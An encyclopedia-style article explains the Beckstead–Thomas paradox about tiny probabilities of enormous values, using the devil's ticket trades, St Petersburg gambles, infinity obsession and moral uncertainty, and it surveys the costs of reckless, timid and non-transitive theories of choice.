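# The Beckstead–Thomas paradox of tiny probabilities and enormous values

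## The devil's tickets: why a theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive

The Beckstead–Thomas paradox is a result in ethics and decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It concerns options that offer a tiny chance of an enormous good. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023) proved that every theory for ranking such options has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, ranking a tiny chance of something vast above any sure good. It may be timid, ranking an unlimited gain no higher than avoiding a tiny drop in the probability of success. Or it may be non-transitive, ranking A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

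The paradox starts from a story in which there is no afterlife and God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap this ticket for one that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999, and the person accepts. The devil then offers 100 years at 0.999 times the previous probability, and the trades continue on the same terms. After an hour, they have made 50,000 trades.

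| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 1 in 2 |
| 6,905 | 10^6,905 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

The person dies that night. Together, the trades replaced a guaranteed year of life with almost certain death, yet it is hard to say which one was a mistake. Each trade multiplied the years by ten and reduced the probability of getting them by a tenth of a percent of its previous value, so turning down any one of them looks far too cautious.

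Going by the average number of years does not help, because every trade raises the average. The first trade turns one sure year into an average of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 years, and each later trade multiplies the average by 9.99 again, so after 50,000 trades it is about 10^49,978 years. Meanwhile, the chance of getting any of those years halves about every 693 trades. Someone who goes by the average would still take all 50,000 trades, and more if they were offered.

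Beckstead first told the story in his doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). That version had 10,000 trades at 0.9999 each and mistakenly put the final chance at about one in 20,000, when the correct figure is about 0.37. He and Thomas reworked the chapter, with the numbers above, as a Global Priorities Institute working paper, *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2020). *Noûs* published it online in 2023 and in print in June 2024 (Beckstead and Thomas 2024).

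### The three conditions and the proof

The general result needs a few terms. A prospect is an option whose possible outcomes have stated probabilities. A payoff is an amount of some good, such as years of life or lives saved, counted from a fixed baseline. Each ticket is a prospect with one payoff; if the ticket fails, the holder gets the baseline, which here means dying that night. In these terms the three conditions are:

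- *Recklessness.* Take any finite payoff x and any probability p above zero. Some finite payoff y is large enough that a chance p of y is better than x for certain.
- *Timidity.* Take any standard, however strict, for when two probabilities count as close. There are a finite payoff x and two close, positive probabilities, p and a slightly lower q, such that no finite payoff at q is better than x at p.
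- *Non-transitivity.* Some prospect A is better than another, B, which is in turn better than a third, C, yet A is not better than C.

A theory is reckless or timid relative to a type of good, so it could be timid about years in a single life and reckless about the number of lives saved.

Now suppose that a theory is not timid about years of life. Then, under at least one standard of closeness, the devil can always improve on the current ticket: for any slight cut in its probability, some larger payoff makes up for the cut. Say that the standard is 0.1 percent. The devil starts from one sure year, cuts the probability to 0.999 and offers whatever payoff makes the new ticket better. He then repeats the step. After 27,618 cuts the chance is below one in a trillion, and by making the last cut a little smaller he can reach one in a trillion exactly. Each ticket is better than the one before it,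 so if "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the sure year. The same argument works from a million sure years down to one chance in 10^100, so a transitive theory that is not timid must be reckless.

If each cut is a fixed percentage, the descent cannot stall, since repeated multiplication by 0.999 eventually goes below any positive number. Beckstead and Thomas used percentages in 2020, but their published definition allows any standard of closeness, including one on which the permitted cuts shrink as the probability nears some value. The sequence might then run 0.6, 0.55, 0.525, 0.5125 and so on, approaching one half without reaching it. Beckstead and Thomas prevent this with the modest assumption that the numbers that count as close to a given probability include everything in some interval around it. Once the sequence enters the interval around one half, one slight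 cut can take it to one half and another can take it below. In mathematical terms, the stretch from the target probability up to 1 is compact, which guarantees that finitely many slight cuts will cross it.

The argument also does not depend on the devil's particular numbers. In his thesis, Beckstead noted that the payoffs could grow as cubes (1, 8, 27, 64) while the probabilities fell in equal steps of one in a hundred million. The payoffs need not be years of life either. Some people think an endless life would become tedious, so extra years would eventually add nothing, and they may feel comfortable refusing a late trade. Francis, in *Summary*, a digest of the working paper, avoids this objection by letting each ticket save ten times as many lives as the last. Tedium is not a concern in this version because the extra lives belong to different people.

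### Bounded and unbounded value

The most common theory ranks prospects by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Whether this theory is reckless or timid depends only on whether the value of payoffs has an upper limit.

Let v(x) be the value of payoff x, with the baseline at zero. Suppose first that value is unbounded, meaning that for any good payoff and any number n, some finite payoff is worth more than n times as much. Then for any good payoff x and any tiny probability p, taking n = 1/p gives a finite payoff y with v(y) greater than v(x)/p. Multiplying both sides by p shows that the expected value of the long shot, p × v(y), exceeds v(x), so the theory is reckless. The converse also holds. If the theory is reckless, then for any n, a 1/n chance of some finite payoff y is better than x for sure, so v(y) must be more than n times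 v(x), which means value is unbounded.

This makes some familiar moral theories reckless. Total utilitarianism values a population by the sum of the wellbeing in it, so n additional good lives are n times as valuable as one. Combined with expected value, it is reckless about creating good lives. Adding a concern for equality or extra weight for the badly off does not by itself put an upper limit on value.

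A theory that avoids recklessness in this framework needs a bounded utility, which means that the scale it uses to weigh outcomes has a ceiling no finite payoff exceeds. Utility need not equal value here, since a person may think the billionth year of life exactly as good as the first and still give it less weight in a gamble. Suppose the dying person gives t years a utility of t/(t + 100). Then 100 years have a utility of 0.5, 100,000 years have about 0.999, and no number of years has a utility of 1. A person who multiplies these utilities by the probabilities takes the first five trades, because each raises the expected utility, and then holds a ticket for 100,000 years. The sixth trade would cut the probability by 0.1 percent, but 100,000 years are already within 0.1 percent of the ceiling, so the person refuses, and would refuse even if the devil offered 10^50,000 years at once.

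That refusal is an instance of timidity, and a ceiling on utility produces one however close together the two probabilities must be. For any probability p and a slightly lower q, if a payoff's utility is more than q/p of the ceiling, no payoff at probability q can match it at probability p. Other departures from expected value help less than one might hope. Lara Buchak's theory of risk lets a cautious person give a small probability less weight before multiplying it by utility, but as Beckstead and Thomas point out, any weight above zero times an unlimited utility is still unlimited.

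The trilemma also has a negative version, with years of suffering in place of happy years. A negatively reckless person prefers 1,000 certain years of suffering to a one-in-a-trillion chance of a far longer period. A negatively timid person sometimes turns down a vast reduction in possible suffering because it would make that suffering slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas think their case against timidity is, if anything, stronger here. It is hard to believe that another year of misery matters less because many years of misery came before it.

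### Giving up transitivity

Someone who rejects both recklessness and timidity may reject the last step of the proof, which assumes that betterness is transitive. On this view, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Larry Temkin, who supervised Beckstead's thesis, has argued at length for taking such a view seriously. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) describes two questions he puts to audiences. Is it better to suffer a certain pain, or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long? And in a very long life, is it better to have fifteen mosquito bites a month plus two years of torture, or sixteen bites a month and no torture? By his estimate, well over 95 percent choose the shorter pain in the first case and the extra bite in the second, no matter how long the life. But enough small reductions in intensity, each with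 a large increase in duration, lead from the torture to the extra bite. If the first answer is right at every stage and betterness is transitive, the torture is the better option, which contradicts the second answer.

Temkin explores the explanation that how good an option is can depend on which alternative it is compared with. For the tickets, the size of the payoff would then matter most when comparing neighbours, whose probabilities hardly differ, and the probability would matter most when comparing the first ticket with the last. For many years he concluded that "better than" is not transitive. By 2014 he thought this too strong, and said he had shown that several attractive principles cannot all be true. He compared himself to a juggler who must drop one of several valuable balls and cannot decide which.

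Temkin has also argued that transitivity conflicts with judgments about lotteries, though his argument differs from the devil's. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* found a fatal flaw in his proof, but also a way to build a better one. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, doubts that such conflicts count for much against transitivity, since there is very strong independent reason to reject the combinations of claims that conflict with it. Beckstead and Thomas grant that a reader could take their paper as support for non-transitivity, but they are not inclined to do so and leave the question largely to others.

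Rejecting transitivity causes a problem when the devil lays all 50,001 tickets on the bed and asks the dying person to pick one. If ticket 0, the sure year, is better than ticket 50,000, then every ticket is worse than some other ticket: ticket 1 beats ticket 0, ticket 2 beats ticket 1, and so on up to ticket 50,000, which loses to ticket 0. No ticket is the best choice. Temkin makes the same point about buying a car. Shoppers compare two models, discard the worse and compare the other with the next model. This method makes sense only if a discarded model could not have beaten the eventual winner.

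Circular preferences let the devil drain the person's money, in what is called a "money pump". Suppose the devil charges one cent per trade, taken from the money the dying person means to leave to the children. Ten times as many possible years in exchange for a tenth of a percent of the probability is surely worth a cent, so the person pays 50,000 times and ends up $500 poorer with a nearly worthless ticket. The devil then offers the original sure year for one more cent, and the person accepts because they rank it above the last ticket. The person now holds the ticket that God gave them, has lost $500.01, and has the same reasons as before to start again.

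This does not refute every non-transitive theory, because the trilemma's condition requires only that the last ticket not be better than the first. If neither is better than the other, the person has no reason to pay to trade the last ticket for the first, though the earlier trades still lead to almost certain death. A person who foresees the whole cycle could also refuse the first trade, but they would then keep a ticket they rank below the one offered. Their ranking would no longer guide their choice, which is the main purpose of ranking options.

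### Is the argument a sorites?

A less drastic reply treats the devil's offers as a sorites paradox. If removing one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap, then repeating the step often enough makes a heap of a single grain. Most philosophers blame the vagueness of the word "heap", and Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, gives the same diagnosis of the devil's offers. He keeps transitivity and rejects recklessness, which he and several other authors call "fanaticism". In his view, some probabilities are so small as to be negligible, and a larger payoff can make up for a slight cut in probability only while the probability stays above that level. Each step of the argument therefore tacitly assumes that this particular cut does not turn a non-negligible probability into a negligible one. That assumption looks true at every step, just as it looks true of each grain that removing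 it leaves a heap.

People who ignore small probabilities have often tried to name a threshold, and Barrett collects some of their figures. The Comte de Buffon proposed one in 10,000 in the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet one in 144,768, and the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton one in two quadrillion. Someone using these thresholds on the devil's sequence would stop at about trade 9,206, trade 11,877 and trade 35,215 respectively. Each figure looks arbitrary, especially Condorcet's, because it is so precise. Barrett answers that the threshold is vague, so no exact figure is worth defending. He adds that a vague threshold fits people's actual judgements. They judge that a slightly smaller chance of vastly more is always better when the probabilities are far above the threshold, but that a plainly negligible chance of anything is not better than a solid chance of something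 good.

Thomas's *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (2021), published before the paradox appeared in *Noûs*, examines how vagueness could make every step in such a sequence look right even if one is wrong. It uses supervaluationism, a theory on which a vague claim is true if it holds on every reasonable way of making the vague word precise. Suppose that every trade between Buffon's and Monton's is a reasonable place to draw the line, and that expected value breaks ties between tickets whose chances are both negligible. There are then about 26,000 possible lines, and the claim that a given ticket is better than its predecessor is false on at most one of them. Each claim is therefore true or very nearly true, so a reasoner who relies on two or three will hardly ever go wrong. But a reasoner cannot safely rely on all 50,000, because every possible line makes one of them false.

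Derek Parfit objected to this approach, arguing that each step in a sorites supposedly makes no difference, whereas each step in arguments like the devil's makes things better. Thomas replies that any such argument contains a sorites. His construction carries over to the tickets, where it has exactly the same form as the argument about the heap. Call a probability "redeemable" if some payoff at that probability is better than one sure year. The probability 0.999 is redeemable. If one probability is redeemable, a slightly lower one seemingly must be too. Hence one chance in 10^21 is redeemable.

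Beckstead and Thomas say that probability, unlike wellbeing, has a precise and well-understood scale with no natural boundary between high and low. This is a stronger objection to a sharp threshold than to a vague one, because "tall" is vague even though height can be measured to the millimetre. A more serious doubt is whether "better" can be vague at all if moral facts don't depend on how people talk. Thomas acknowledges this doubt but thinks moral vagueness is too common to deny. Barrett gives the everyday example of a parent's inattention, where no exact number of seconds separates an innocent lapse from negligence.

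Even if Barrett is right, his view is still timid. Wherever the threshold is, any standard of closeness will count some probability just above it as close to some probability just below it. A good payoff at the higher probability is then at least as good as any payoff at the lower one, however large. Because this holds for every way of drawing the line, the theory is timid on Thomas's account of vagueness, and only the probabilities at which it is timid are indeterminate. A theory of vagueness that rejects classical logic might avoid this conclusion, but it would also have to give up much ordinary reasoning.

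Barrett argues that a break in the sequence would seem incredible even if it existed, as the cut-off for baldness does, so our incredulity is weak evidence against it. This makes timidity considerably easier to accept, but it is still odd that, at the threshold, a loss of probability as small as one part in a trillion outweighs every possible gain. The argument also applies only to judgments that compare neighbouring probabilities, so an objection to timidity that does not depend on a long series of small steps needs a different reply.

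## The St Petersburg coin and infinite payoffs: the costs of recklessness

Under a reckless theory, it can be right to accept all 50,000 of the devil's trades. That is hard to accept, but a defender can reply that people have poor intuitions about such small probabilities and large payoffs. Other objections to recklessness rely on general principles of choice, and the oldest starts from the St Petersburg gamble, which has no largest prize.

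Barrett describes the St Petersburg gamble, an eighteenth-century puzzle, in terms of happy lives. A donor can pay to have a coin flipped until it lands heads. If that happens on flip n, 2^n happy lives come into existence.

| First head on toss | Probability | Happy lives | Probability × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
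| n | 1/2^n | 2^n | 1 |

Every possible toss adds one life to the expected value, and there is no limit to how many tosses the first head could take, so the expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which exceeds every finite number. Someone who maximizes expected value would choose the coin over saving a million lives for certain, although the coin has only about one chance in 500 of producing more than 1,000 lives.

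Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, set out a version of the reasoning that needs only finite sums. Suppose the coin stops after n tosses and produces nothing if it has not landed heads by then. This shortened gamble has an expected value of n lives. The full coin never does worse and sometimes does better, so it is worth more than n lives. Since this holds for every n, the coin is better than any finite number of lives. Yet it can only produce a finite number, so it is better than any of its possible outcomes, and the donor would have to regard even a trillion lives as a disappointment.

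### A coin for every reckless theory

Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness alone is enough to produce this result, without assuming expected value theory. For any payoff x0, such as one life, recklessness implies that some payoff x1 is large enough that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x0 for sure. Likewise, a 1/4 chance of some x2 is better than x1 for sure, and in general a 1/2^n chance of some xn is better than x(n-1) for sure.

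How fast these payoffs must grow depends on the theory. Under expected value theory, the first four could be 1, 3, 13 and 105 lives. A more cautious theory of the kind Buchak developed might square each probability before multiplying it by the number of lives, in which case the payoffs would have to be something like 1, 5, 81 and 5,185. The generalised St Petersburg gamble pays xₙ if the first head comes on toss n.

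Two principles now come into conflict. *Statewise dominance*, which Beckstead and Thomas call outcome-outcome dominance, is the principle that an option sure to turn out at least as well as another is at least as good. The *prospect-outcome principle* is that one option is better than another if it is better than each of the other's possible outcomes. The argument runs as follows:

1. For any n, compare the gamble with a simpler bet that pays xn if the first head comes on toss n, and nothing otherwise.
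2. The gamble pays the same as the bet on toss n and more on every other toss, so by statewise dominance it is at least as good.
3. The bet is a 1/2^n chance of xn, which is better than x(n-1) for sure.
4. By transitivity, the gamble is better than x(n-1).
5. Since n could be any number, the gamble is better than every one of its own possible outcomes.
6. By the prospect-outcome principle, the gamble is better than itself, which is impossible.

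A reckless theory that keeps transitivity must therefore drop one of the two principles. Beckstead and Thomas find both compelling, especially statewise dominance.

Russell and Isaacs show how dropping the prospect-outcome principle could do harm in practice. Their character Lin values every dollar equally, however many she has, and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble that pays in dollars. A stranger across town offers her a ticket for a separate but identical coin, plus $100, in exchange for hers. The round trip costs $50, so the swap looks worthwhile and Lin sets off. On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, which makes that ticket worth $16. Her own ticket, still undecided, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's coin had shown, so she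 was certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

Lin loses money even when she foresees the trade. In a variant, the stranger is on the way to tell Lin how her own ticket turned out, and will then offer her the other ticket for $100. Lin knows that she will accept, whatever the result. For now, she would rather pay $50 and keep her own ticket than pay $100 and have the stranger's, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. She could have gone to the meeting, refused the offer and kept her ticket for nothing.

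Some philosophers would excuse Lin by treating her choices at different times like the moves of different players, who can each be rational even if together they lose money. Russell and Isaacs answer that this would also excuse the losing sequences of choices that many decision theorists use to defend expected utility theory in ordinary, finite cases. Anyone who finds those defences persuasive has the same reason to object to Lin's preferences.

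The main timid theories avoid the problem. For the dying person whose utility for t years was t/(t + 100), a St Petersburg coin that gives years of life is as good as about 6.6 years for sure, so it is worse than many of its possible outcomes. Another timid approach, *tail discounting*, ignores the best and worst ends of a prospect when their probability is below a threshold, except to break ties. With Monton's threshold of one in two quadrillion, the coin that creates lives is worth about 51 lives. Barrett gives 46, but a chance that small corresponds to about 51 tosses.

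On the usual treatment, the St Petersburg coin and a half chance of it both have the value "infinity", which is one reason decision theorists have given for insisting on bounded utility. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, removes that reason by using the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinite numbers obeying the ordinary rules of arithmetic. He writes ω for the infinite number he assigns to the endless sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, taken one whole number at a time. By adding up the contribution of each possible payoff in order of size, he values the coin at log2(ω), rounded down. This is infinite but far smaller than ω, and a half chance of the coin is worth half as much. This may help to defend recklessness, although the figure depends on the order of addition, since adding toss by toss gives ω instead.

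Ord's method does not restore the prospect-outcome principle, because the coin is still worth more than any of its possible outcomes. Russell and Isaacs argue that no system of infinite numbers could solve this problem. Ord's method gives the coin exactly the same value as an endless life whose only good days are days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each worth one unit. But the life contains infinitely many good days, while every outcome of the coin has finite value. The life is therefore better than every possible outcome of the coin and, by the prospect-outcome principle, better than the coin itself.

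### Infinity obsession

Recklessness causes further trouble if a payoff could be infinite, like the eternity in heaven that Pascal thought worth any finite sacrifice. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *infinity-obsessed* if it ranks any positive probability of an infinite payoff above every sure finite payoff. Although its definition covers only finite payoffs, recklessness leads to infinity obsession in a few steps.

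Recklessness, statewise dominance and transitivity together imply that a one-in-a-trillion chance of living happily forever is better than 1,000 happy years for sure. By recklessness, there is some finite number, y, such that a one-in-a-trillion chance of y happy years is better than the sure 1,000. Replacing the y years with endless happy life, and changing nothing else, gives an option that is certain to turn out at least as well. By statewise dominance, this option is at least as good as the chance of y years, so by transitivity it is better than the sure 1,000. The same argument works for any finite payoff and any positive probability. It doesn't rely on the prospect-outcome principle, so it still applies to reckless theorists who have rejected that principle because of the coin.

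Infinity obsession is also more extreme than recklessness. A reckless person will turn down a particular finite prize if the chance of winning it is low enough, but an infinity-obsessed person will turn down an infinite prize only if the chance is exactly zero.

The problem gets worse if we add the principle that A is better than B overall if it is at least as good when some event happens and better when it does not. Let A be a two-in-a-trillion chance of endless life, with immediate death otherwise. Let B be a one-in-a-trillion chance of endless life, with a million happy years otherwise. Suppose that A gives endless life whenever B does, so the two are equally good in those cases. In all other cases, B gives a million happy years for certain and A gives a tiny chance of endless life, which the infinity-obsessed prefer. The principle then implies that A is better overall, although it almost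 certainly means immediate death. Beckstead and Thomas add that similar reasoning makes any chance of a generalised St Petersburg gamble better than any sure finite payoff, so a similar obsession would arise even if infinite payoffs were impossible.

Beckstead and Thomas think this matters in practice, because current cosmology leaves open the possibility of infinite payoffs and it is hard to claim that an action has exactly zero effect on the chance of one. Barrett considers the reply that such effects always cancel out, and finds it suspiciously convenient. If the effects do not cancel out, an infinity-obsessed person should devote everything to tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. Since nobody can estimate those differences, the person may have no idea what to do.

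Beckstead and Thomas offer a partial reply. Perhaps the best way to pursue infinite value is to do whatever best promotes the survival and flourishing of humanity's descendants, since an advanced civilisation would be better placed to achieve an infinite payoff if one is possible. This would also lead to an enormous number of good lives, so the infinity-obsessed and everyone else might largely agree about what to do now, though for different reasons. For the infinity-obsessed, the main reason to prevent climate change would be that doing so slightly raises the chance of someone eventually finding infinite value. Their main reason to avoid smoking would be the chance of living until someone does, and the awfulness of lung cancer would hardly count.

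The agreement might also end. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and correctly believe, with great confidence, that an infinite payoff is impossible. They can spend vast resources on building an extremely good but finite utopia, or on researching how to achieve infinite value. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research. Each failure will make them more confident that the research is hopeless, but they will continue until they are completely certain, which may never happen.

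Better arithmetic for infinite values does not help here either. On Ord's scale, a probability p of gaining ω is worth pω, which is more than any finite value and more than the St Petersburg coin. Ord accepts this and concludes that we must either abandon the standard axiom of continuity, which rules out such infinite gaps in value, or revise it to allow infinitesimal probabilities.

### Can a person who doubts recklessness avoid it?

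Someone persuaded by these objections might settle on a timid theory. But it is hard to be certain that every reckless theory is false, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that any doubt at all may be enough to make the person's own preferences reckless. They make three assumptions:

- Each moral theory that the person takes seriously ranks simple prospects, those with finitely many outcomes, by expected utility.
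- The person's own preferences also rank simple prospects by expected utility.
- If every one of these theories ranks A at least as high as B, the person does too, and if at least one of them also ranks A strictly higher, the person strictly prefers A. This is the *Pareto assumption*.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining the preferences of the members of a society. Applied to moral theories, it implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights. If one of those functions has no upper limit, then the sum has none either and the person is reckless, except in unusual cases where another theory cancels it out.

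For example, suppose a timid theory assigns saving n lives a utility of n/(n + 100), and a reckless theory assigns it n. Let the timid theory have a weight of 1 and the reckless theory a weight of one in a billion. Saving 1,000 lives for sure then has a utility of about 0.91, nearly all of it from the timid theory. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^21 lives has an expected utility of about 1, nearly all of it from the reckless theory, so someone who weighs the theories this way prefers the long shot. Reducing the reckless theory's weight only increases the number of lives needed for the long shot to be preferred.

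Some defenders of using expected utility for moral uncertainty reply that whatever solves the problem of tiny probabilities elsewhere will solve it here too. Baker (2024) doubts this in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. A decision theorist may insist that a rational person's utility function has an upper bound, but moral theories come with their own scales of value. Total utilitarianism's scale has no upper bound, so a person who adds one is considering a different theory.

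Other philosophers reject the assumptions. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend "My Favourite Theory", on which a person follows the moral theory they find most probable. Someone with 60 percent confidence in a timid theory and 40 percent in a reckless one would then be timid, contrary to the Pareto assumption. Brian Weatherson doubts that there are any interesting rules about how moral uncertainty should affect preferences.

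Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, suggest that a morally uncertain person imagine a representative of each moral theory, with the representatives negotiating over what the person does. They start from the idea that a theory's influence should be proportional to the person's confidence in it, and they count avoiding fanaticism among the benefits of bargaining. One of their main objections to the expected-utility approach is that different moral theories may have no common scale of value. Beckstead and Thomas's argument does not depend on such a scale, because it works with any positive weights. To escape the argument, a supporter of bargaining has to reject the Pareto assumption or deny that a morally uncertain person's preferences must follow expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas allow that the argument may count against applying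 expected utility theory to moral uncertainty rather than in favour of recklessness.

### The case for recklessness

The intuition against recklessness may still be unreliable. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which one group would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another would pay to save 2,000. If people cannot feel the difference between those numbers, their reactions to 10^50,000 years of life may be poor evidence. Beckstead and Thomas add that anyone who received a real offer like the devil's would suspect a trick or a hallucination, and this suspicion may affect judgements even about imaginary cases where the offer is genuine. Barrett replies that his opposition to fanaticism grows stronger on reflection, and cites the coin and infinity obsession as reasons. The proof about the coin does not depend on feelings about large numbers, so a bias in those feelings cannot undermine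 it.

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* gives a more direct argument, limited to rescues in which each person either lives or dies. A volcano threatens two islands, one with one inhabitant and the other with four. A boat captain is certain to reach the one-person island if he tries, but has only a 1/3 chance of reaching the four-person island, and he cannot try both. Suppose first that nobody knows who is on which island, and that each of the five people is equally likely to be the one who is alone. If the captain heads for the one-person island, each person has a 1/5 (3/15) chance of survival. If he heads for the four-person island, each person has a 4/15 chance, which is the 4/5 chance of being there multiplied by the 1/3 chance that the boat arrives. Heading for the four-person island is therefore better, because it gives everyone a higher chance of survival.

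Now suppose the captain knows who is where. The same numbers of people live or die as before, whatever the sea is like. If it does not matter which people survive, the large island must still be the better choice.

The reasoning applies to any numbers, so it leads to recklessness about the number of lives saved. Suppose there are n people on the small island and m on the large one, and the probability of reaching the large one is p. Going to the small island gives each person a survival chance of n/(n + m), and trying for the large one gives each person a chance of pm/(n + m). Trying for the large island is therefore better whenever pm is greater than n. If the small island has 1,000 people and the chance of reaching the large one is one in a trillion, trying for the large island is better if its population is above 10^15.

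The argument does not rely on expected value theory. No one has to trade a good outcome for a small chance of a better one, because each person is choosing between a higher and a lower chance of the same thing. Even people who ignore tiny probabilities when comparing payoffs of different sizes could prefer the higher chance. An opponent has to say that the captain's choice can be worse even though it improves everyone's chances. That seems implausible with five people, but less so with 10^15, when heading for the large island improves everyone's chances but everyone still almost certainly dies.

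Kowalczyk also explains why refusing a long shot can be sensible even if recklessness is true. Suppose an expert reports a chance of 1 in 80 quadrillion of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the estimate could be off by just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so it is unclear whether the long shot is better than saving one person for sure.

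The argument faces a problem when infinitely many people are in danger. Kowalczyk imagines them in a row. One plan has a 1/3 chance of saving just the first person, a 2/9 chance of saving the first two, a 4/27 chance of saving the first four, and so on. The other plan has a 1/3 chance of saving just the second person, a 2/9 chance of saving the next two, a 4/27 chance of saving the four after that, and so on. The first person is certain to survive under the first plan and certain to die under the other. Everyone else is twice as likely to survive under the first plan, so that plan seems better. But both plans save the same number of people in every case, so they are equally good if it does not matter who survives.

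Kowalczyk could avoid the contradiction by limiting one of his principles to cases with finitely many people, but he admits that this looks arbitrary. In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell (2023) uses St Petersburg-style lotteries to argue against separability, the principle that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on things that neither option affects. Russell suspects that such repairs indicate a problem with the underlying ideas.

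Kowalczyk answers that "better" may have no settled meaning in infinite cases. He compares Galileo's puzzle about whether there are as many square numbers as whole numbers. The two can be paired off one to one, which suggests that there are equally many, but the squares are only some of the whole numbers, which suggests that there are fewer squares. Mathematicians can extend "as many as" to infinite collections in either way, and both extensions agree about finite ones. Likewise, there may be several equally good ways to extend "better" to infinite rescues, all of which agree that the reckless choice is right when the numbers are finite. This would make the choice between his principles less arbitrary, but it would not deal with the generalised coin, because on any of these meanings a transitive ranking that is reckless about lives saved still has to violate either statewise dominance or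 the prospect-outcome principle.

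## Lives in a distant galaxy: the costs of timidity

Anyone who keeps transitivity and both of those dominance principles has to be timid, and the simplest way to do that is to put a ceiling on utility. This is why the dying person whose utility for t years was t/(t + 100) refused the sixth trade. The fifth ticket has an expected utility of 0.994016. The sixth works with a probability of only 0.994015, and since utility is always below 1, its expected utility must be lower than that.

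Ordinary caution does not make a person timid. In expected utility theory, caution means that each extra life saved adds less utility than the one before. If the utility of saving n lives is the square root of n, for example, then saving 10 lives for sure is better than an even chance of saving 9 or 11. But the square root of n has no upper limit, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10^27 lives is still better than saving 1,000 for sure. Caution leads to timidity only when it is extreme enough to put an upper limit on utility.

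Buchak's theory, which builds in caution by adjusting probabilities instead, also needs a ceiling on utility to be timid. If it squares each probability and utility is simply the number of lives, one chance in a trillion counts as one in 10^24, and the long shot again ranks higher once it offers more than 10^27 lives. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, since the adjustment already accounts for caution, a ceiling most naturally means that there is a limit to how good outcomes can be. It is hard to believe that the value of saving lives has such a limit.

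### Ignoring small probabilities

Another approach leaves value unlimited and disregards unlikely outcomes. Monton and Nicholas Smith have defended versions of a rule that Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714, which treats any outcome with a probability below some threshold as impossible. But the verdict then depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose the devil offers ten happy years with probability 1/2. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very unlikely. Someone who lists them separately would ignore them all and see no value in the offer.

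Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas propose as a repair, ignores extreme outcomes instead of individually unlikely ones. With a threshold of one in 100,000, a payoff counts as extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. The theory compares prospects by their expected value, assuming the payoff is not extreme. The even chance of ten happy years therefore counts in full, no matter how finely one describes them. But the theory ignores a one-in-a-million chance of 10^80 lives, so it prefers one life for sure.

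### What timid theories refuse

A defender of timidity might say that even a slight drop in the probability of an enormous payoff is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas respond with the example of a raffle. There is a 0.1 chance that someone draws the golden ticket, in which case a machine saves 1,000 lives. An engineer could modify the machine to save 10,000, but it would then have a 1 percent chance of a fault that reduces the number to 999. The modification saves 9,000 more lives with probability 0.099 and one fewer with probability 0.001, so it seems clearly better. The next modification raises the number saved to 100,000 if the machine works and lowers it to 998 if there is a fault. After 1,000 modifications, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise saves nobody.

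A transitive theory that ranks the original machine at least as high as the final one must reject one of the modifications. For example, if the utility of saving n lives is n/(n + 1), the sixth modification makes things worse. It raises the main figure from 100 million to a billion and lowers the faulty figure from 995 to 994. Losing that one life is 99 times less likely than the gain, yet no increase in the main figure, however large, could make up for it.

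Other drawbacks depend on the type of timid theory. A ceiling on utility can lead to extreme caution even when the odds are 50-50. Suppose 10^10 happy years bring utility very close to the ceiling. One gamble gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The first gamble can be better, because the extra second of misery can outweigh all the extra happy years, which add almost no utility.

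Tail discounting usually agrees with expected value at such odds, but it ranks one life with a probability just above its threshold at least as high as 10^80 lives with a probability just below it. It also permits long shots almost as objectionable as those it excludes. If the threshold is 0.00001, then for any sure payoff, a 0.000011 chance of some larger finite payoff is still better. Beckstead and Thomas allow that a vague threshold might ease this problem, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable.

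Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that any transitive theory that avoids recklessness must have one of two faults. Either multiplying every payoff by the same number can change a ranking, or tiny differences in probability can matter more than any difference in payoff. The utility function n/(n + 100) has the first fault. It ranks a 0.9 chance of saving two lives above saving one for sure, but ranks saving 1,000 for sure above a 0.9 chance of saving 2,000. Many people would comfortably make the same switch. Wilkinson replies that if every life has the same value, the second choice is just the first repeated a thousand times.

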